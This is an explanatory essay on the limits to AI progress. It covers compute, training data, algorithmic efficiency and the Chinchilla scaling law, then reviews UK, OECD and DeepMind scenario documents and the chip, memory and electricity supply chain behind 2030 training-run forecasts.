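# What limits the pace of AI progress: computing power, training data and the similarity of AI developers

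## What AI progress depends on

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means that new systems can do things older ones could not, or do the same things more cheaply or reliably. Most of today's leading systems are large language models, which take in text, and often images and sound, and produce text, computer code or instructions to other software. Developers create such a model by setting up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and tuning those numbers on examples until the output is good, rather than by writing out rules for its answers. How good the output gets depends on how much computing power developers use, the amount and quality of their data, and how effectively their methods use both.

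AI progress depends on computing power, training data and better methods, and each has a supposed limit. Chips, electricity and money are scarce, and people have written only so much text. Some critics add that when many companies build nearly the same model, the field tries fewer ideas and its methods improve more slowly. Judging these claims requires a few terms and one formula from 2022.

### How developers build a model

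Olmo 3 is a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The larger version has 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports what each stage of building it cost.

The developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This happens for trillions of tokens. Computing power, or "compute", is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic arithmetic step of a chip. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard estimate that each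 token takes about six FLOP per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that is roughly 2×10^11 FLOP per token. Pretraining the larger Olmo took about 1.05 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. The team next trained it on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and its attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens. Generating them used 87% of the energy in the training stages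 specific to that version.

In reinforcement learning, FLOP counts understate the share of time spent generating attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about ten FLOP per parameter for each token of an attempt: two to generate it, two to check it against a reference copy of the model, and six to train on it. But generation is slow because a model writes its answers one token at a time. In the Olmo project, generating a batch of attempts took about eight times as long as learning from it.

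Using a trained model is called inference. Generating a 10,000-token answer with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo takes about 6×10^14 FLOP, which is a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, but every answer requires more compute.

Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 went to development, which included failed runs, trials of different data mixtures and searches for good settings. The final training runs took the rest. Olmo is a small project by industry standards, but the pattern seems to hold at major companies too. The same paper cites an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs use only 10–23% of research compute at three of them. A shortage of compute can therefore make the final model smaller or reduce the number of ideas its developers can test.

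### The Chinchilla scaling law

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where C ≈ 6ND

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in FLOP. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited training data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N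 and D grow.

Making a model 1% larger and its dataset 1% smaller leaves compute about the same. The model penalty falls by α percent of its value, and the data penalty rises by β percent of its value. If the fall is larger than the rise, the change is worth making. The best split between model size and data is the point where the two effects cancel. Because α and β are nearly equal, parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute.

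This contradicted the accepted advice from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who had concluded in 2020 that ten times the compute called for a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that this was a single comparison at large scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the correction was equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, with larger gains for larger models.

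The formula has held up better than its first published values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28). In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a chart in the original paper and found that these values fit it badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the fit worse. The original fit recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected fit (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35, β = 0.37) gives about 20, in line with the two other methods in the 2022 paper. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), which extracted the chart's data again, also supports equal growth of parameters and data. But the uncertainty on the exponent is more than forty times what the original paper reported.

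The rule of thumb D ≈ 20N gives the model size and amount of data for a given compute budget. Substituting it into C = 6ND gives C = 120N². For a budget of 6×10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of the largest training run for which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has an estimate, N is the square root of 5×10^23, or about 700 billion parameters, and D is about 14 trillion tokens. With a hundred times the compute, both numbers rise tenfold and the developer needs 140 trillion tokens, which is why people worry about the supply of human-written text.

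The same calculation shows diminishing returns. With the corrected fit, the two penalties add up to about 0.069 in the smaller run and about 0.030 in the run with a hundred times the budget. The total loss drops by only 2%, from 1.89 to 1.85. Both runs lie far outside the range of the original experiments, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Whether 2% is a lot depends on what the model can do afterwards, which the formula doesn't measure.

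### What has changed since 2022

Few developers now follow the 20-to-1 rule, because it minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company that expects many users will often train one on far more text than the rule specifies. The table uses figures from van Duijn and colleagues and, for its last row, from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI's technical report on a Chinese model.

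| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA-2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| LLaMA-3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, so each token passes through only a small part of the network. Counting only the active parameters, its pretraining took roughly 10^25 FLOP. That is a sixth of the compute in the worked example, but the model trained on more than twice as many tokens. Developers therefore reach the limits of the text supply sooner under current practice than they would under the Chinchilla rule.

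Reinforcement learning, once a small final step in training, has also become a main use of compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained base, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 needed less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. The Chinchilla law does not cover these gains because it predicts next-token error after pretraining, and a model can become much better at mathematics or programming without any change in that error.

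The third change is that users can now choose how much inference compute a model uses. DeepSeek-V4 has several levels of reasoning effort, and its smaller version matches the larger one on reasoning tasks when given a bigger thinking budget, though it still trails on knowledge. In 2026 Moonshot, another Chinese lab, announced on its Kimi website a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3, which has low, high and maximum settings. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs, which would leave developers with a cost that recurs at every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that data on the returns to reinforcement learning are limited. Both can be right, since a cost that recurs with every use can still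 fall each year.

Developers still put compute into pretraining, alongside the two newer uses. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* describes pretraining growth as having stalled around the end of 2024, which was a fair description of OpenAI at the time. But SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, and models such as Kimi K3 are larger than their predecessors.

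### Effective compute and how fast it grows

Better methods do the same work with fewer operations. If a new technique reaches last year's result with a third of the FLOP, each chip can in effect do the work of three. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. It multiplies three yearly factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in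 ten years. The report warns that every factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound.

The hardware factor is the best established of the three. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, but it barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Growth in spending is harder to pin down because it depends on whose spending is counted. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5 times a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Worldwide, the combined computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter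 has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That figure already includes the improvement in chips, so spending on them must have grown only about 1.7 times a year. On this basis, hardware and spending together contribute 2.5 instead of 3.75, and the yearly total falls from 11 to between 7 and 8. The leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply only while they keep taking a larger share of it.

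The estimates for algorithms are by far the least certain. Anson Ho, who reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Putting that range into the DeepMind calculation gives results from about 7 to nearly 190. The data are poor because researchers need pairs of models that reach the same score with different amounts of training compute, but there are few such pairs and developers seldom disclose the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made the comparison directly and got results from 2 to 400 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running models, as opposed to training them, by about 3 times a year, within a total price fall of 5 to 10 times.

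The three factors may not be independent, in which case it is wrong to project each one separately and multiply them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, from about 6 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10^15 FLOP to about 26 times at 3×10^16 FLOP. By this account, the change of design explains 72% of the efficiency gained (on a logarithmic scale) at the compute levels of 2023, and most of the remainder comes from the Chinchilla correction. The apparently steady progress in algorithms would then come largely from two inventions whose benefits grew with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gain from algorithms would have been much smaller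 if compute had not grown. A slowdown in chips would then also slow the gains from algorithms.

The evidence for this comes from very small models, however. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, but the conclusions extend to 10^23. Ho also suggests that much of the gain credited to algorithms may instead come from better training data. He thinks this is the more likely reason capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. If so, part of that gain depends on the supply of good training data.

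### When an input becomes a binding constraint

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits progress at a given time, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 is a small-scale example. The chips that updated the model's parameters were idle about 75% of the time because they were waiting for other chips to finish generating attempts. Adding more parameter-updating chips would not have sped up training.

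The Chinchilla formula shows the same thing on a larger scale. Suppose the developer with 14 trillion tokens gets the hundredfold budget but can find no more text, and so puts all of it into a larger model. The penalties then fall from 0.069 to about 0.040, where balanced growth would have brought them to 0.030. A balanced increase of only 22 times would have done as well. And because the data penalty stays at 0.032 whatever the size of the model, even unlimited compute would be worth no more than a balanced increase of about 70 times. Data does not stop progress in this example, but it takes most of the value out of further compute. (The formula also assumes that nobody reuses text, generates new text or trains in some other way, and developers now do all three.)

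The input that most limits progress can also change. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, treats compute as the input that sets the pace. It argues that enough text and other data remain for some years of growth, and that reasoning models can use compute to generate training data from their own attempts at problems. This judgement applies to general-purpose language models in the present decade. In a field with few records to learn from, such as a rare disease, a lack of data might limit progress before compute does.

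Much of the public argument about limits conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that an input is finite. This is true of human text, chip factories and electricity, but it doesn't show when the limit will matter. The second is that an input's growth is slowing, which can be measured. The computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since, which still doubles it every nine months. The third is that the slowdown holds back capabilities, so that AI would be improving faster if the input had kept growing at its old pace.

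Evidence that an input is growing more slowly is not evidence that AI capabilities are too. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Capabilities therefore sped up while the growth of chip sales slowed. Chips could still matter, because the stock of chips kept growing throughout, developers had found a productive new use for compute in reinforcement learning, and a shortage may take a year or two to affect finished models. The index might have risen even faster with more chips. Testing this requires evidence on how capability measures, such as the length of task a model can complete, respond when compute growth changes and methods do not.

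## How government and company documents describe the limits

Governments often plan for AI with scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how the coming years might go. The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote the five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) so that departments could test their policies against very different futures. AI progress slows by 2030 in two of them, continues at roughly its recent pace in two more, and accelerates sharply in the fifth. All five include a shortage of compute, which slows research in some and mainly limits how widely people can use the results in others.

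### Why progress might slow

In Slow Burn, a scenario from the Government Office for Science, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of compute, current network designs reach their limits, and good datasets are scarce "for many specialised work tasks". In Open Frontier, the other slow scenario, AI reaches the same level of capability, but progress is slow because conflict disrupts supply chains and developers can't get enough chips. The office doesn't say which explanation is more likely.

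"Slow" is relative, since in both scenarios AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. People remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work, partly because reinforcement learning needs an automatic grader. A computer can check whether a program works, but nobody has an automatic test for a good negotiating strategy.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and advises on policy. They also consider the possibility that progress stops, which is not among the UK office's scenarios. To quantify their four trajectories, they extend measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time,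 measured by how long a skilled person would need. For software tasks, they start from a time horizon of 137 minutes that doubles about every seven months.

| Trajectory | Assumption about the time horizon | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Growth ends after one more doubling | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
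| Progress continues | Each doubling takes seven months | 24 days | Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip power |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month | The cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

A day in this table means 24 hours of work, not one working day. The comparisons illustrate different kinds of limit. Airliners stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery slowed because researchers had already found the easiest drugs to find with existing methods. A shortage of compute or data is a third kind because money and effort can sometimes relieve it.

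Hobbs and colleagues suggest several causes for the two slower trajectories without ranking them. Larger models and more reinforcement learning might bring smaller gains than before. Developers might fail to obtain enough data, chips, electricity or investment, or the public might turn against the technology. Hobbs and colleagues argue against a complete stop because researchers will probably find some better methods in five years, and scaling up would still bring some gains even if they were disappointing. As evidence against a slowdown, they cite a Goldman Sachs projection that the five US companies with the largest budgets would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. Investment on that scale shows that companies expect to profit from more compute, but it is weaker evidence about future capabilities because, as the paper acknowledges, some of those chips will serve existing customers.

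The Government Office for Science reports that METR's time horizon had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month in which the OECD paper appeared. That is three times the level at which Hobbs and colleagues described progress stalling until 2030. AI could still hit a plateau, but it would be at a higher level on this measure.

Even if the best systems stopped improving, much would still change, because existing capabilities keep getting cheaper. In their Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the compute cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. In both sets of government scenarios, companies also keep finding uses for existing models after progress slows.

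### What would still limit fast progress

In the two middle scenarios from the UK's Government Office for Science, AI systems do much of the work of AI research by 2030, "but with diminishing returns, as compute and high-quality data constrain progress". The office doesn't explain this further. One possible reason is that an automated researcher may propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but each one needs chips to run. Hobbs and colleagues raise the same objection to their accelerating trajectory, and add that new ideas may become harder to find. How far a shortage of chips would hold back automated research is disputed.

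Data remains a concern even in Take-Off, the fastest UK scenario. Companies get the data they need by spending billions on synthetic data, which AI models produce, and by paying people to record their screens while doing tasks that are still difficult for AI.

The scenarios also distinguish between the compute used to develop models and the compute used to run them. In Slow Burn, a lack of compute slows the development of new models but doesn't stop businesses from using the ones they have. In Augmented Growth, one of the middle scenarios, demand exceeds the capacity of the electricity grid and the supply of data centres, so organisations have to choose where to use AI. Each shortage can make the other worse, because chips that are serving customers can't run experiments at the same time.

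Genewein and colleagues look further ahead, to the step from AI that matches people to AI that outperforms large human organisations. They list seven things that might slow that step, each with possible remedies. In condensed form, their list is:

| Possible friction | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, data from models' own attempts, methods that need less data |
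| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, new infrastructure |
| Today's kind of neural network can't match people | New designs and training methods |
| Research gets harder as easy discoveries run out | AI that chooses better experiments |
| Models learn human concepts and can't form their own | Learning by interaction, many systems working together |
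| Nobody can reliably grade work beyond human ability | AI help in building and running tests |
| Governments or the public slow AI on purpose | Competition between companies and between countries |

The remedy for the data shortage is mostly more compute. Developers can run a model for longer than usual on a problem and use its best answers to train the next model. They can also run simulations and train on the results. Genewein and colleagues conclude that if this works, data will be a source of friction and not a fundamental barrier. But every example produced this way uses chips that developers could have used for something else, so the limits on data and compute are not fully separate.

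A similar difficulty affects several other remedies. AI income pays for new infrastructure only if the systems keep getting more useful, and AI makes research easier only if it has already improved. Each remedy looks plausible while the other frictions are mild, but if several frictions became severe at once, some of the remedies would weaken. The DeepMind paper doesn't estimate how likely that is, and it describes the importance of each friction as an open research question.

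### Limits on everyone and limits on some

The UK Government Office for Science once classified these constraints differently. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), prepared for an international summit in November 2023, lists five "critical uncertainties". These include capability, or how good AI becomes, and, separately, "ownership, access, and constraints", which covers what limits the availability of AI systems. That edition describes compute, data and funding as barriers that smaller companies must overcome to compete with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

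In 2026 the office moved constraints into the capability category, explaining that they have "a more direct correlation" with it. A policymaker would now read a chip shortage as affecting how advanced AI becomes, rather than who can build and use it. The description of the lowest capability score now begins with the words "Constraints slow progress". Under the old arrangement, scarcity could easily coincide with fast progress, and two of the 2023 scenarios combined very high capability with the lowest score for access.

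How a shortage of hardware or data affects the gap between AI developers may depend on its severity. The Government Office for Science notes in its 2026 edition that expensive hardware and data may leave frontier development to the richest companies, so a moderate shortage could widen the gap. But if the shortage is severe enough to stall those companies, makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may catch up.

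Government strategies still treat shortages largely as a question of who has the inputs. The White House says in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) that US energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and it calls for large new scientific datasets. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) proposes up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and more access to data for European developers. The "AI Plus" guidelines, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, call for advances in AI chips, very large computing clusters and better datasets.

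A chip shortage in one country does not necessarily slow AI progress worldwide. If US export controls keep advanced chips out of China, companies elsewhere may buy them instead, leaving the world's total compute almost unchanged. But a war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would affect every leading developer. The UK office says that Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, so its Open Frontier scenario concerns world progress as well as one country's share.

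### Whether any document names similarity

Homogeneity of development is the degree to which different organisations use the same methods, data, hardware and goals to build AI. The UK office's 2026 list has eight sub-uncertainties under capability, including compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, but not homogeneity. DeepMind's seven frictions don't include it either. A single sentence in the OECD document comes closest to describing it.

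| Document | Main limits | Conclusion about pace | Nearest it comes to similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, written in 2023 | Compute, data and funding, as barriers for smaller developers | Slow and fast progress both possible | A few large companies dominate |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Compute, specialised data, current architectures | Progress may slow, continue or accelerate | Market concentration; dependence on one architecture |
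| Hobbs and colleagues | Compute, data, energy, investment, weaker returns to scale | All four trajectories plausible | "Consolidation versus diversity" in research |
| Genewein and colleagues | Seven frictions | Unclear whether any will halt progress | Today's neural networks may be insufficient |

In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues write that it is uncertain whether the concentration of money, compute and talent in a few companies would speed or slow progress, and that the effect depends on the benefits of "consolidation versus diversity in AI research and development efforts". Whether consolidation or diversity is more beneficial is the right question, but they offer no evidence on it.

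Elsewhere the idea appears only indirectly. The UK office writes at length about market concentration and observes that the leading systems have very similar capabilities, but it is concerned with prices, profits and political power. Concentration isn't the same as similarity, because the number of companies doesn't determine how much their research programmes differ. In the office's Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and progress still slows.

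The Government Office for Science warns that human-level AI could arrive much later than 2030 if the Transformer architecture turns out to have fundamental limits. This risk depends partly on how alike developers are, because a flaw in one design would matter less if several leading developers were already building on others. The office doesn't make that connection. Genewein and colleagues expect bigger changes of approach to come mainly after developers reach the limits of the present one. If so, developers would become less alike when they most needed to, though perhaps after a delay.

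The DeepMind report does discuss homogeneity among AI agents that work together. Human groups gain from members with different specialisms, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far a group of identical models could gain in the same way. This resembles the argument about companies, but it concerns copies of a model rather than the people who decide what to build.

Among the national strategies, China's comes closest to a policy on the similarity of AI developers. Its AI Plus guidelines call for support for several technical routes and for new model architectures, but they don't establish that a lack of variety has slowed anyone down.

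### How much weight the documents can bear

A scenario is a consistent story chosen because it differs usefully from the others, while a forecast states how likely an outcome is, and later events can show how good the forecaster was. The UK office says that estimating the likelihood of its scenarios is outside its scope, and Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to theirs.

The UK office built its first set of scenarios from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. It removed those that made little sense, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative, not the most likely. Two slow scenarios out of five therefore don't amount to a 40% chance of a slowdown, and the causes given in Slow Burn explain an imagined event.

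The OECD numbers also call for caution, because Hobbs and colleagues describe the 10% speed-up in their accelerating trajectory as "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, AI would reach that trajectory's level in 2027; at 3% faster, it would take until 2034. The paper comes closest to a forecast in its interviews with nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 fitted the slowing and continuing trajectories, though all nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

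Users of scenarios can also drop the ones that don't interest them. When the UK's health department adapted the 2026 set, it assumed high AI capability from the start and kept only the three scenarios in which progress continues or accelerates. That was reasonable for a department asking how hospitals would cope with advanced AI, but it meant the exercise didn't consider slower progress.

The documents share much of their evidence, so they are less independent than they look. The UK office's 2026 reference list has 11 entries under Epoch AI's name. Hobbs and colleagues rely on a 2024 Epoch AI study for their view that compute and data can keep growing until about 2030. Genewein and colleagues cite a paper by Epoch researchers for the date when human-written text might run out. All three documents use METR's work on time horizons.

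Some of the same people also worked on more than one of these documents. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, advised on or reviewed the UK scenarios, as did Shane Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind report. A sentence about what robots can do in the fastest UK trajectory matches the first part of a sentence in the OECD paper word for word. The OECD sentence goes on to say that robots would still largely lag behind people. The claims could still be correct, and few groups other than Epoch AI collect this kind of data. But if Epoch AI has misjudged how long compute can keep growing, the error will probably appear in all three documents, so their agreement is not evidence against such an error.

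Figures taken from other sources also go out of date. The Government Office for Science says that the performance of the leading computing clusters doubles every ten months and that clusters in 2028 could therefore be up to 20 times as powerful as today's. At that rate, clusters at the end of 2028 would be only about eight times as powerful as those in June 2026.

The time horizon is a more serious case. An annex to the UK scenarios repeats METR's older finding that it doubles every seven months. But according to the introduction, it rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. In the middle scenarios, AI completes software tasks of a month or longer by 2030. If a month is about 160 working hours, AI would reach that point in spring 2028 at the seven-month rate and early in 2027 at the three-month rate. METR's tasks are tidier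 than most real work, and the office says that its scenarios don't simply extend one measure. Even so, the future that the office calls a continuation could include a considerable slowdown on this measure.

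## Chips, memory and electricity

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, the 2024 Epoch AI study that Hobbs and colleagues relied on, estimated how large a training run the world's chip factories and power grids could support by the end of the decade. More than two years later, many of its figures can be checked against what has happened. Doing so requires some knowledge of how AI chips reach a working data centre, because a shortage at any step can hold up all the others.

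### From silicon wafer to power grid

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin silicon disc on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit before cutting them apart into dies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all AI chips, working from designs by Nvidia and others. Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights told a seminar that expanding a chip factory takes three years or more (박, *AI가 바꾼 공식*, 2026). But Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the most advanced wafer supply in 2025. If wafers ran short, these companies could probably outbid makers of phones and laptops because AI chips have high profit margins.

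TSMC then joins each processor die to its memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its process, CoWoS, places the die and several stacks of memory side by side on a shared base. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, so they have almost nobody left to outbid and can grow only as fast as TSMC adds capacity. Packaging is quicker to expand than wafer production. In 2024 TSMC planned to raise its CoWoS output from about 14,500 wafers a month to about 34,000 within a year. But new packaging plants need complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff, and when they fall behind, finished dies have to wait.

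Those stacks contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. The main makers of HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Nvidia can't sell a chip without its memory, even if the processor die is finished and TSMC has room to package it. The four designers also used over 90% of the HBM supply by value.

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the finished chips in servers, along with networking equipment and ordinary processors and memory. In one of Nvidia's current designs, a single cabinet, or rack, holds 72 AI chips that work as one machine. Assembly needs much less specialised equipment than chipmaking, so manufacturers can expand it sooner. When a server is late, it is usually because a part hasn't arrived.

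Cloud and AI companies install the servers in data centres, which power and cool them. Once a company has land, equipment and electricity, it can extend a site quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025. (An H100-equivalent, a common unit for comparing different chips, is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.) When construction falls behind, expensive chips lose value in storage.

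Finally, a data centre needs electricity, usually from the grid, and this step has the longest delays. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI reported waits of up to two years for a new transformer, about five years for a new US power plant to connect to the grid, and about ten years for a transmission line. Companies can avoid some of these delays by installing their own gas turbines or buying power from an adjacent plant. Amazon signed a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but two utilities tried to limit it to 300 megawatts, arguing that Amazon was avoiding its share of the grid's costs. A company can also split a training run between sites on different grids.

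### The 2024 forecast for 2030

When Epoch AI did the study, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. The researchers asked whether this could continue until 2030. They considered four possible constraints, which were electricity, chips, data and latency (the minimum time that each step of training takes). For each one, they estimated how much of the input one developer could obtain and how large a training run it would allow. They concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be technically possible by 2030, which is about 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They didn't predict that any company would pay for such a run.

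| Constraint | Supply for one training run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Electricity, several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |

A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI expected electricity to become the limiting factor first, then chips.

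The researchers based their estimate of the power a run would need on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including its share of networking and cooling, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but they expected three changes to reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. Chips would become four times as energy-efficient, calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would double the work done per watt, and training runs would last three times as long, spreading the work over more days. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's training, or 6 gigawatts.

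Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that works with utilities, later estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The earlier figure falls within that range, but it depends heavily on the three savings. If training runs don't get longer, the same calculation gives about 17 gigawatts.

The supply estimate is more sensitive to its assumptions. Epoch AI put the capacity of US data centres at about 40 gigawatts in 2024 and projected growth of 15% a year, to 90 gigawatts in 2030. Websites, cloud storage and other ordinary uses would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the 6 the run needs. Because AI gets only what other uses leave, small changes in the growth rate have large effects.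 If capacity grew by 12% a year instead, it would reach about 79 gigawatts, leaving 19 for AI and only 5 for the largest run.

Chip supply left a wider margin. Epoch AI expected production of AI processors to grow by 30% to 100% a year, with growth limited by chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the middle of that range, one developer could use about 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run by 2030, enough for 9×10^29 FLOP. The target of 2×10^29 FLOP needed only about 20 million H100-equivalents.

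### How the forecast compares with late 2026

A developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year would need to be at about 5×10^26 FLOP in September 2026 to reach 2×10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database of models, lists its training compute as about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, the highest estimate for any model. That is nearly twice what was needed, so growth of 3.5-fold a year would now be enough to reach 2×10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030. However, the estimate is uncertain, and the database has no compute figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest.

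The supply of chips has also grown quickly, although less quickly than in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is now growing about 2.5-fold a year. It estimates that the total stock of chips sold so far has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

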